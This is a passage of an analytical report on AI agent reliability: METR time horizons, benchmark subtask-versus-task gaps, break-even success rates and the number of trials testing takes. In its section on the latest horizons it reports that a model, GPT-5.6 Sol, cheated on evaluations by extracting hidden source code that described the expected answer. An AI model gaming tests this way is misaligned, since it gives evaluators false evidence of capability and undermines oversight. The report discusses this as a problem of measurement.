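The shortage of tasks was worse in METR's first set. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong post, criticised it for having only 14 tasks of between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at roughly 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but never at the six that took two to four. Its official horizon of 59 minutes was a compromise that fitted neither group. Most of those six tasks were about cybersecurity, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have held back on training in that subject, but it offers no direct evidence.

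The same post argued that the steady exponential growth in horizons follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve. A METR employee replied in the comments by fitting a different curve, which also gave an exponential trend. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and to models' overall scores on them rising at a steady rate. The growth trend is therefore much more reliable than any single model's horizon, since a twofold error, though large for one model, is small compared with growth from seconds to hours.

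### Other kinds of work

Human time predicts success well only if longer tasks are also harder. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined nine existing benchmarks to find out where this is true. Leading models had 50% horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, but they were growing about as fast, so this kind of work was roughly two years behind.

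In some kinds of work, length made little difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, success would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that the number of reasoning steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. Similarly, in the accounts job, doubling the length of a bank statement makes it only slightly harder to find one payment, whereas doubling the number of invoices doubles the chances to misread an amount.

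Price predicted success no better than video length did. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. This surprised METR, since expensive jobs presumably take longer. METR disregards a horizon when, for most models, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. A plain percentage score is more informative for such work.

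Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and need no knowledge of a particular company or project. METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR adds in its January note that none of the tasks involve working with other people, as most projects lasting months do. It is therefore unclear whether a horizon of several months would describe an agent that can replace an employee who reports to a manager every week, or one that needs no supervision.

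### Should people's own success rates set the standard?

All the horizons so far use a fixed success rate, usually 50% or 80%, however long the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026), another LessWrong post, argues that people don't maintain a fixed success rate on longer tasks either. METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes. If the testers' success rate kept falling along the same curve beyond the longest tasks tested, they would succeed at only about 3% of tasks lasting a month. An AI system could then do better than people at every task length and still never reach a 50% horizon of a month.

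The post proposes a different measure, the longest task at which an agent is still more reliable than the human testers, which is where their two logistic curves cross. GPT-5's curve starts higher than the humans' but falls faster, and the two cross at about four and a half hours. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

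The measure becomes unstable when the two slopes are nearly equal, because nearly parallel lines cross very far away. Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40 in the post's units and the human testers −0.38, so the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post warns against taking that number literally. With the same 50% horizon but the shared slope from METR's cross-validation, the curves would cross at about 37 hours (own arithmetic).

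The human curve is just as uncertain. METR has played down its testers' success rates, partly because the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The post therefore repeats the calculation assuming that better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the measured 22%. Under that assumption, Opus 4.5 outperforms people only on tasks of up to 36 minutes. The projected date for AI to surpass people at every task length moves much less, from September to December 2026, but that projection assumes that growth keeps accelerating in a particular way.

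An employer choosing between an agent and a person wants to know which does the job better, so comparing the two is reasonable in principle. However, METR's testers are a poor stand-in for employees. Their curve puts their success rate at 38% on four-hour tasks (own arithmetic), and a bookkeeper who closed the accounts correctly in only 38% of months would be fired. The comparison would be far more useful if the timings came from people who have a reason to finish and can ask a colleague for help.

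### The latest horizons

Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of that model at 16 hours or more, where 16 hours was the most METR's tasks could reliably measure. The 80% horizon was about four hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an essay that criticises the use of such charts in forecasts.

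Cheating has since made the measurements harder to interpret. METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how evaluators treated attempts in which the model exploited the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. If evaluators miss the cheating, they record a success without evidence that the model can do the work. Counting the attempt as a failure, however, may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly.

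According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update still shows exponential progress by models on tasks with automatic checks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the best recent models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Horizons for real work inside AI companies are much shorter than benchmark horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours (own arithmetic). The OpenAI figure includes the essay's upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, so it is an interpretation of OpenAI's data.

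Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers would need perhaps a tenth as long for the same work, according to the essay. A task that METR counts as 160 minutes might then take them 16. That adjustment would still leave the benchmark estimates three to four times too long (own arithmetic), and messier work could account for the rest.

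## Why can progress look nearly complete while whole tasks still fail?

An agent can pass nine out of ten checks in its tasks and still complete only one task in five. If the remaining failures come from many rare obstacles, the agent may look almost finished for years. If most of them come from a single obstacle, whole-task success can stay low for a long time and then rise within months.

### Gaps within the same runs

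*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 administrative tasks in a simulated hospital, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment or appealing a refused claim. The agents had to carry information between a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. The benchmark has 1,698 subtasks, about 13 per task, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of that task's subtasks. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89.7% of subtasks but completed only 51.9% of tasks.

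Other kinds of work have wider gaps. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, generated about 6,000 tasks for agents that type commands into a terminal, and had the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt each one. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Marathon*, built 100 repetitive desktop jobs, such as filling in an expense report from a pile of receipts. In each row of the table, both scores come from the same runs:

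| Benchmark | Agent | Parts passed | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital administration (Bedi and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% of subtasks | 51.9% |
| Terminal tasks (Shi and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.4% of checks | 20.9% |
| Repetitive desktop jobs (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 51.4% of subtasks | 11.5% |

The first two agents passed almost the same share of parts, but each terminal task has about 23 checks, nearly twice the number of subtasks in a hospital task. If every part were equally likely to fail and failures were independent, the average pass rates would give completion rates of 25% for the hospital tasks and 8% for the terminal tasks (own arithmetic). Both agents completed more tasks than that because their errors were concentrated in some of the attempts.

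In the terminal tasks, 54% of unsuccessful runs failed only one or two checks. Often the agent had produced the main file but entered a wrong value in one field or left out a secondary file. Shi and colleagues warn that the number of failed checks doesn't show how hard a result is to repair, since a single check may cover an essential requirement. Some of these runs may also have failed because the tests were flawed. A model wrote the tests after seeing a reference solution, and validation confirmed that this solution passed, but the tests could still require something the instructions never mentioned.

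Trying again helped less than one might expect from the near misses, because the agent mostly missed the same requirements again. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 27% of the terminal tasks on one attempt and 35% within three attempts. If every task had had the same 27% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would have completed 61% within three (own arithmetic).

An agent can pass more subtasks than another and still complete fewer tasks. In another setting of the hospital benchmark, agents worked from screenshots and used control software from the models' own developers. GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of subtasks and Opus 4.6 passed 78.4%, but GPT-5.4 completed 26.7% of tasks and Opus 4.6 completed 36.3%. Opus 4.6 missed more subtasks in total, but in fewer tasks. It failed 86 tasks and missed about 3.5 subtasks in each, while GPT-5.4 failed 99 and missed about 2.5 in each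 (GPT-5.4's task rate and all the counts are this report's calculations from the published breakdowns).

Comparing scores from different agents therefore misstates the gap between subtask and whole-task performance. In Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026), Nigam Shah, one of the benchmark's creators, describes "almost a 50% drop." That figure seems to compare GPT-5.4's subtask score with Opus 4.6's whole-task score. The drop was 56 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for Opus 4.6.

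How the screen is presented to an agent matters as much as the choice of model. Opus 4.6 completed 51.9% of the hospital tasks when it could read a labelled list of the buttons and fields on each page. Real hospital portals rarely provide such a clean list. Working from screenshots, it completed 36.3% with Anthropic's control software and 14.8% with the researchers' own software (the last figure is my own calculation).

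On the repetitive desktop jobs, small differences in subtask success went with large differences in completion. GPT-5.4 passed 54.9% of subtasks in jobs that people finish within 100 steps and 47.9% in longer ones, but it completed 16.2% of the shorter jobs and only 6.8% of the longer ones. Some failures came from a single bad decision. In one insurance claim, the agent entered two of the five supporting files, decided the form was ready and went on to the email. A subtask score counts that run as partly successful, though the agent might have handled the other three files just as well if it had continued.

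People completed 82.6% of these jobs, so most of them are feasible. Somewhat oddly, the same people passed only 80.5% of subtasks. If a job requires all its subtasks, the completion rate can exceed the subtask rate only if the two averages weight the jobs differently.

### The work left after 90%

An agent can have a high subtask score and still be unable to do some kinds of work at all. In the hardest-step model, an agent that can do 90% of subtask types, and always fails at the rest, finishes 12% of 20-subtask tasks. An agent that can do 99% finishes 82%. The first 90 points of subtask score therefore add only 12 points to the completion rate, and the next nine add 70. When tasks have 200 subtasks, even an agent that can do 99% of subtask types finishes only 13% of them (own arithmetic).

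These figures assume that every type of subtask is equally common. If the 10% of types that the agent can't do make up only 1% of the subtasks in real work, the agent finishes 82% of 20-subtask tasks instead of 12%. A checklist showing that an agent has nine out of ten abilities is therefore hard to interpret without data on how often each ability is needed.

How long it takes to get from 90% to 99% and beyond depends on the tail of the difficulty distribution. Suppose again that the share of subtasks harder than an agent's ability a is a^(−k). To cut that share tenfold, the agent's ability has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/k). Since ten is about 2 to the power of 3.3:

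doublings of ability per tenfold cut = 3.3/k

Each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes 3.3 doublings of ability with k = 1 and 1.7 with k = 2. An agent with an ability of 1 always fails on this scale, so going from 0% to 90% success takes as many doublings as going from 90% to 99%. If the job requires 99.99%, an agent at 90% has made only a quarter of the doublings it needs. With k = 1 and ability doubling every year, the rest would take about ten years (own arithmetic).

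If difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a log-normal distribution), each cut takes somewhat less than the one before. The table compares a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 Rasch units with a power law that needs the same number of doublings for the first cut. Its last column adds a 0.1% chance of a random slip on each subtask, which greater ability doesn't reduce (own arithmetic):

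| Share of subtasks out of reach | Doublings needed under the power law | Doublings needed under the bell curve | Failures per subtask, including slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 1% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.1% |
| From 1% to 0.1% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 0.2% |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.11% |
| From 0.01% to 0.001% | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0.101% |

All four cuts together take 24 doublings under the power law and about 17 under the bell curve. Even under the bell curve, the agent needs 11 doublings after it reaches 99%.

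The last two cuts reduce the share of subtasks the agent can't do from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, but because it also makes random slips, its failure rate only halves. On 200-subtask tasks, its success rate rises from 67% to 82% and then levels off (own arithmetic). After that, only fewer slips, or checks that catch them, can raise it. Someone who watched only the final score might conclude that the agent had stopped getting more capable.

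The formula measures progress in doublings of ability, and nobody knows how much time or money each doubling takes. Self-driving cars offer a rough test, because developers have worked on the same task for decades.

### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team until 2022, called this problem a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. By his rough count, Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

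Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations early. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did 98% of the steering, though they worked the pedals. Karpathy recalled taking a faultless ride around 2014 in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. One such ride is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that fails on one ride in ten would still give a faultless ride 90% of the time, and a car that fails on one in 10,000 would do so almost every time.

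Forecasts based on such progress were too optimistic. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be using self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. But in 2020, Tesla had no robotaxi service, and Waymo had only just opened fully driverless rides to the public, in part of the Phoenix area.

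In the 2025 interview, Karpathy still called the deployments "pretty minimal". That description is now out of date for Waymo. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, the company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week by 2026, and now operates in 15 markets. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported in September that Waymo was opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

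Rare obstacles turn up often when a service gives enough rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator figures showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Something that goes wrong on one ride in 100,000 would have happened about 15 times that month. If rides grow tenfold, a company has to cut its failure rate to a tenth to keep the number of failures constant (own arithmetic).

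Road construction has been one of the harder obstacles. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles controlling traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department said similar incidents had occurred in May, so the problem had lasted about six months. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

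Technical reliability, regulation and cost all limit where these cars drive. Regulation explains why Waymo left California's freeways, but the company also stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It may have wanted to fix the fault first, or to protect its reputation. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. The cost of those empty miles could keep a robotaxi company small even if its cars never made a mistake.

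Waymo can also shorten the tail by choosing where to drive. When it stopped offering freeway rides, it removed a group of difficult situations in one day, but some passengers had slower journeys. The finance office could similarly leave the contract decision to a person and give the agent the other 19 subtasks.

The history of self-driving cars shows that many years can pass between a convincing demonstration and a dependable service. It is weaker evidence that each extra nine of reliability takes equal work, because Karpathy's count is only an impression from one company. To test that claim, analysts would need failure rates on the same kinds of road over many years. Ride counts wouldn't be enough, because they also depend on permits, fleet size and demand.

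### Scores that stay near zero and then rise

An agent can improve greatly at subtasks while its whole-task score stays near zero, so it is just as easy to conclude wrongly that nothing is improving. If an agent's success rate on each of 20 independent subtasks rises from 50% to 80%, its end-to-end success rises from about one in a million to 1.2%. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, it would complete about one. A further rise from 80% to 95% on each subtask takes end-to-end success to 36% (own arithmetic).

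Some abilities, including arithmetic with several digits, seemed to appear suddenly once language models reached a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method produced many of these jumps. GPT-3 models seemed to learn arithmetic abruptly if an answer counted only when it was entirely right. When the researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same models improved smoothly with size. Using more test questions, they also found that smaller models scored very low, but not zero, under the strict scoring.

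Their result helps explain the jumps, but the jumps still matter because the finance office needs accounts that are entirely right. The smoother score can give early warning that the strict score is about to rise.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, none of the models in the published breakdown completed any desktop task that would take a person more than 163 minutes, though partial scores on long tasks stayed high.

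Scores on the benchmark as a whole have risen quickly. In June 2026, its best result was 20.6% of tasks completed, with an average partial score of 54.8%. By September, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSIAgent*, could list much higher scores:

| System | Average partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 34.7% |
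| RSIAgent | 79.0% | 42.7% |

From the first row to the last, the completion rate doubled while the partial score rose by less than half. The last row isn't a fair comparison, though. RSIAgent, which combines two openly available models, practises in the software before the test, and the part of the system that sets the exercises has access to the test task. Zhu and colleagues ran it on 82 of the benchmark's 108 tasks and copied most of the other scores from company reports, whose tests may have used different tasks or settings. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is still large, and it involves no such practice.

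Even this rise was more gradual than the product rule predicts. If every task had 27 independent and equally difficult checkpoints, a system that passed 79% of them would complete only 0.2% of tasks (own arithmetic), and the completion rate would rise steeply only once the partial score passed 90%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so systems become reliable on some much earlier than on others, and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps on individual ones.

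Zhu and colleagues saw such jumps when they followed three tasks through eight rounds of practice. An agent's notes about the software could grow for several rounds without changing its score, and then the score jumped when the agent solved a remaining problem. By the eighth round, the agent scored 100% on editing a video and booking a railway ticket, and 80% on repairing a presentation. Across the 82 tasks, practice raised the number completed only from 31 to 35 (own arithmetic).

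### One obstacle or many

The success rate on whole tasks is likely to rise suddenly when most tasks share one obstacle and the agent is already reliable at everything else. Suppose the accounts agent gets each of 19 subtasks right 99.5% of the time but makes the right decision about the contracts only 2% of the time. It then closes the accounts correctly in 1.8% of attempts. If an update raises its accuracy on the contracts to 99.5% as well, its success rate jumps to 90%, while its average subtask rate rises only from 94.6% to 99.5% (own arithmetic).

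A long wait is likely when the failures have many unrelated causes. Suppose instead that the agent fails nine jobs out of ten because of 100 obstacles, each equally common and never more than one in the same job. For example, one supplier sends handwritten invoices and another changes its name mid-month. Removing each obstacle raises success by 0.9 percentage points. If developers remove ten a year, they need a decade to remove them all (own arithmetic). With a heavy tail, progress is even slower, because developers fix the most common obstacles first and each later fix helps fewer jobs.

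The hospital benchmark contains an example of each pattern. Opus 4.6 completed none of the 15 orders for medical equipment when it worked from screenshots with the researchers' own software, but completed 11 with Anthropic's control software. All of these orders require the agent to transfer documents, which agents in the researchers' software often avoided. With the new software, Opus 4.6's success at handling documents rose from 49% to 92%. The change helped much less with appeals against refused claims, where completed tasks rose from 10 to 15 out of 60 (counts calculated for this report). Most of those appeals require medical judgment, and the agent got only 61% of such subtasks right even with the better software. This comparison only illustrates the difference between the patterns, because the new software improved several skills at once and 15 orders is a small sample.

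Training on the right kind of work can remove many obstacles at once. Bedi and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on recorded attempts at 100 of the hospital tasks and tested it on the other 35. After training, it completed 14 of them, up from 6 (own arithmetic from the published rates). The test tasks used the same simulated websites as the training tasks, so the gain might be smaller at a hospital with different software. Self-driving developers can't as easily collect examples of every strange situation on the road, which may be one reason their wait has been longer.

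Task length also matters. An agent that can do 99% of subtask types is useful for 20-subtask jobs but not for 200-subtask ones, so the same progress can look sudden in an office where jobs are short and very slow in one where they are long.

The finance office can find out which case it is in by recording the first error in every failed attempt. If the first error involved the contracts in 40 of 50 failures, one improvement could change the result within months. If the 50 failures have 45 different causes, a better average score on the subtasks gives little reason to expect correct accounts soon.

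## How reliable must a system be to deploy, and can that be measured?

The success rate an agent needs depends on how much a success is worth, how much effort it takes to check the result, and how much damage an unnoticed failure does. A 30% success rate can be enough for one job, while 99% is too low for another. When the required rate is very high, testing whether an agent reaches it can take thousands of trials.

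### A break-even rule

Let V be the value of a success, such as the wages saved because nobody had to do the work. Let c be the cost of checking a result, L the loss from a failure that nobody notices, and m the share of failures that the check misses. If the check catches a failure, a person does the job as before, so only the cost of the check is lost. An agent with a success rate of p then earns this much per task on average:

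gain = p × V − c − (1 − p) × m × L

The gain is above zero when:

p > (c + m × L) / (V + m × L)

If nobody checks, c is 0 and m is 1, so the agent has to succeed more often than L/(V + L). If the check catches every failure, the break-even rate is only c/V. The table applies the rule to three jobs (own arithmetic, with invented costs):

| Job | Value of a success | Cost of checking | Failures missed | Loss from a missed failure | Break-even success rate |
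|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, perfect tests | $100 | $10 | none | – | 10% |
| Coding, imperfect tests | $100 | $10 | 5% | $500 | 28% |
| Irreversible payment, unchecked | $5 | – | all | $2,000 | 99.75% |
| Irreversible payment, checked first | $5 | $4 | 5% | $2,000 | 99.05% |
| Monthly accounts, unchecked | $200 | – | all | $2,000 | 91% |
| Monthly accounts, reviewed for an hour | $200 | $50 | 10% | $2,000 | 62.5% |

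A programmer can benefit from a coding agent that fails most of the time, as long as tests expose the failures with little effort. Checking helps much less when an agent makes a payment, because it takes nearly as much effort as the agent saves, and a single missed error is very expensive. If checking took as much effort as doing the work, no success rate would justify using an agent whose work has to be checked.

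Checking a very reliable agent's work can waste money. Each payment check costs $4 and prevents a $2,000 loss in 95% of failures, so checking costs more than it saves when fewer than 0.21% of payments fail. The agent can also be less reliable if the person it replaces made mistakes. If the clerk who used to make the payments got 0.1% of them wrong, the unchecked agent could fail on about 0.35% of payments instead of 0.25% and still break even (own arithmetic).

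METR suggests that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because failures are costly and hard to detect. For unchecked work, a break-even rate of 98% means that one failure loses as much value as 49 successes add (own arithmetic). METR also warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more labour.

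*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) argues that agents should be required to be more reliable as they act with less supervision. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. At the other extreme, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

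### Retries and consistency

If tests catch every failure, an agent can try again after each one. Suppose the coding agent in the table's first row succeeds on 30% of attempts, and each attempt earns $20 on average after the cost of testing. If the agent stops at its first success or after five attempts, it makes 2.8 attempts on average, earns about $55 and completes 83% of tasks (own arithmetic, assuming independent attempts). That 83% is its pass@5, which is why pass@k suits work whose results can be checked cheaply.

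Retrying doesn't help once money has gone to the wrong account. If an agent is 99% reliable on each payment and errors are independent, an office that makes 200 payments a month would have only 13% of months without an error (own arithmetic). Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for this kind of work.

The break-even rule uses only the average success rate, since it counts ten errors as ten times as costly as one. Pass^k is useful when the first error costs far more than later ones, for example because the customer leaves. It also helps show whether failures are predictable. If an agent always fails the same tenth of tasks, an office can find those tasks by testing and give them to a person. An agent that fails every task one time in ten has the same average success rate, but there are no particular tasks to hand over.

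On the 467 tasks of *APIFlow-Bench*, the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested differed far more in consistency than in best-case success:

| Measure | Weakest model | Strongest model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five | 85.4% | 92.3% | 7 points |
| Five successes in five | 42.2% | 86.1% | 44 points |

The spread in average single-attempt success fell in between, at 20.5 points. If all 19 models had been equally consistent, chance alone would have produced a spread of about seven points in five-out-of-five success, so the 44-point spread reflects real differences between models. The small model gpt-5.4-mini succeeded on 68.5% of single attempts but completed only 42.2% of tasks on all five attempts. The leading models' two scores differed by only 1.8 to 3.8 points. A cheap model with retries could therefore replace an expensive one where a test can identify a successful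 result, but not where the agent's calls change real accounts or orders.

An agent can give the same wrong answer every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning from patient records, separates cases where repeated runs agree on the right answer from cases where they agree on a wrong one. A hospital that ran an agent three times and trusted unanimous answers would miss every error of the second kind.

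### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that it has not. They tested 15 models released over 24 months, from early 2024 to mid-2026, on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, and on 26 airline requests from *τ-bench*. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

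From these runs they calculated 12 measures of four qualities: consistency between runs, robustness to changes, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The separate measures improved unevenly. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates. Most models coped well with tool failures, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded. On GAIA, the newest models were no better than older ones at giving higher confidence to their correct answers than to their wrong ones, and some were worse. An office needs models with this ability if it wants to review only the doubtful cases.

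The overall score is a poor guide to whether work will come out right every time, because getting the same result on repeated attempts counts for only one-ninth of it. Taking similar actions in a similar order and using similar amounts of computing power count for twice as much (own arithmetic from the score's weights). A customer waiting for a refund doesn't care about the order of the steps, though an auditor may.

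The measure of consistent results is also harder to interpret than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as follows, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average over tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency whether the agent always completes it or never does. If an agent improved from 10% to 50% success on every task, its consistency would fall from 0.64 to 0 (own arithmetic). Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more, but small models would also score well if they failed the same tasks every time.

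They argue that an agent is certain to be reliable only at 100% accuracy, in reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Below 100%, two equally accurate agents can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. They also acknowledge that two benchmarks with one scaffold each cover little of what agents do.

Other results suggest that models become more capable partly by becoming more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on cases in which an agent has to find the root cause of a fault. Depending on the method, Sol solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more cases at least once. The share of cases solved in some runs but not others was 32% to 36% for Luna and 7% to 8% for Sol. The share solved in all three runs was therefore roughly 30 points higher for Sol (own arithmetic).

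Training can have a similar effect. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. On about 500 business tasks, the trained model did clearly better on single attempts. With 20 attempts per task, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once, so training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

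An average success rate can also rise while some tasks get worse. In banking support, the trained model's success rate rose from 48% to 62%. The observed rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks and fell on 28, but only 46 of these changes, in either direction, were large enough to distinguish from chance. An office that replaces its agent's model should therefore retest the jobs that already worked. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs task by task because an overall pass^k can hide such losses.

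Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy depends on what reliability includes. Rabanser and colleagues give good evidence that many models remained sensitive to wording and poor at recognising their own failures as accuracy rose. Their evidence on whether models succeed consistently across repeated attempts is weaker, and on some tasks stronger models improved mostly by succeeding more consistently.

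### How many trials high reliability takes

By the product rule, an agent that fails each independent trial with probability q gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)^n. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below q, the agent must complete enough trials without a failure to bring this probability down to 5% or less. For a failure rate of 1%, that takes 299 trials, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives approximately the number of trials needed.

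The last column of the table shows how rarely an agent must really fail to have a 90% chance of passing the test (own arithmetic):

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Failure rate of an agent that passes nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.035% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.0035% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.00035% |

To be likely to pass the 299-trial test, which allows no failures, an agent needs a failure rate almost 30 times lower than the 1% limit the test is meant to verify. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate would fail the test 78% of the time. Allowing one failure makes the test slightly more forgiving but raises the number of trials to 473 (own arithmetic).

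The finance office closes its accounts once a month, so 299 real trials would take it 25 years. It could also run trials on old accounts or those of other companies, if they resemble its current ones. Directly testing for a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft (own arithmetic). Aviation and nuclear engineers instead model the ways a system can fail and estimate the risk of each. This is much harder for an agent whose possible errors nobody can list.

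Measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, according to METR. Its whole suite has only about 230 tasks, which is one reason estimates of 99% horizons disagree so much. Timing one professional on each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours (own arithmetic).

Such a test also needs almost perfect grading. METR says that the share of broken, unfair or wrongly labelled tasks must be far below 1%. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Even if only one correct answer in 1,000 were marked wrong, a perfect agent would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 tasks (own arithmetic).

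Existing benchmarks can fall far short of this standard. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents scored much higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Their confidence also appeared better calibrated, because a rightly confident agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

### Why repeating one task isn't enough

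An evaluator who can't find 300 tasks can't reliably make up for the shortage by running a few tasks many times. Suppose an agent always completes 95% of the tasks in its job and never completes the other 5%. If the evaluator picks one task at random and runs it 300 times, there is a 95% chance that the agent succeeds every time. The evaluator would then conclude that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. With 300 different tasks, the chance of a perfect score would be about one in five million (own arithmetic).

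Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the uncertainty. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs each N times, the variance of the average success rate is:

variance = v/M + w/(M × N)

Here v measures how much success rates differ from task to task, and w measures how much results on the same task vary between attempts. Adding attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. In their example, the success rates of 20 tasks are spread at random between 0% and 100%, and a simulated agent attempts each task 20 times. The average success rate has a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, about a third of the true value.

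The table applies the formula to four ways of spending 400 attempts, with the same spread of success rates (own arithmetic):

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 4 | 100 | 14.6 points |

The 6.8 points in the third row are the average the formula predicts, while 7.3 came from one simulated set of tasks. Repeats are still necessary for measuring pass^k and finding which tasks an agent does unreliably. But they can't show how the agent will do on work outside the test, and neither can a large number of tasks if they are all alike or come from a different kind of work.

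Using many models doesn't solve this problem either, because models resemble one another. All 19 models failed some of the *APIFlow-Bench* chains. Counting each model as one trial, Wan and colleagues calculated that up to 14.6% of similar models might still pass such a chain at least once in five attempts. But the 19 models came from only about seven separate training processes, and with seven trials the upper limit rises to 34.8%.

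### The O-ring theory

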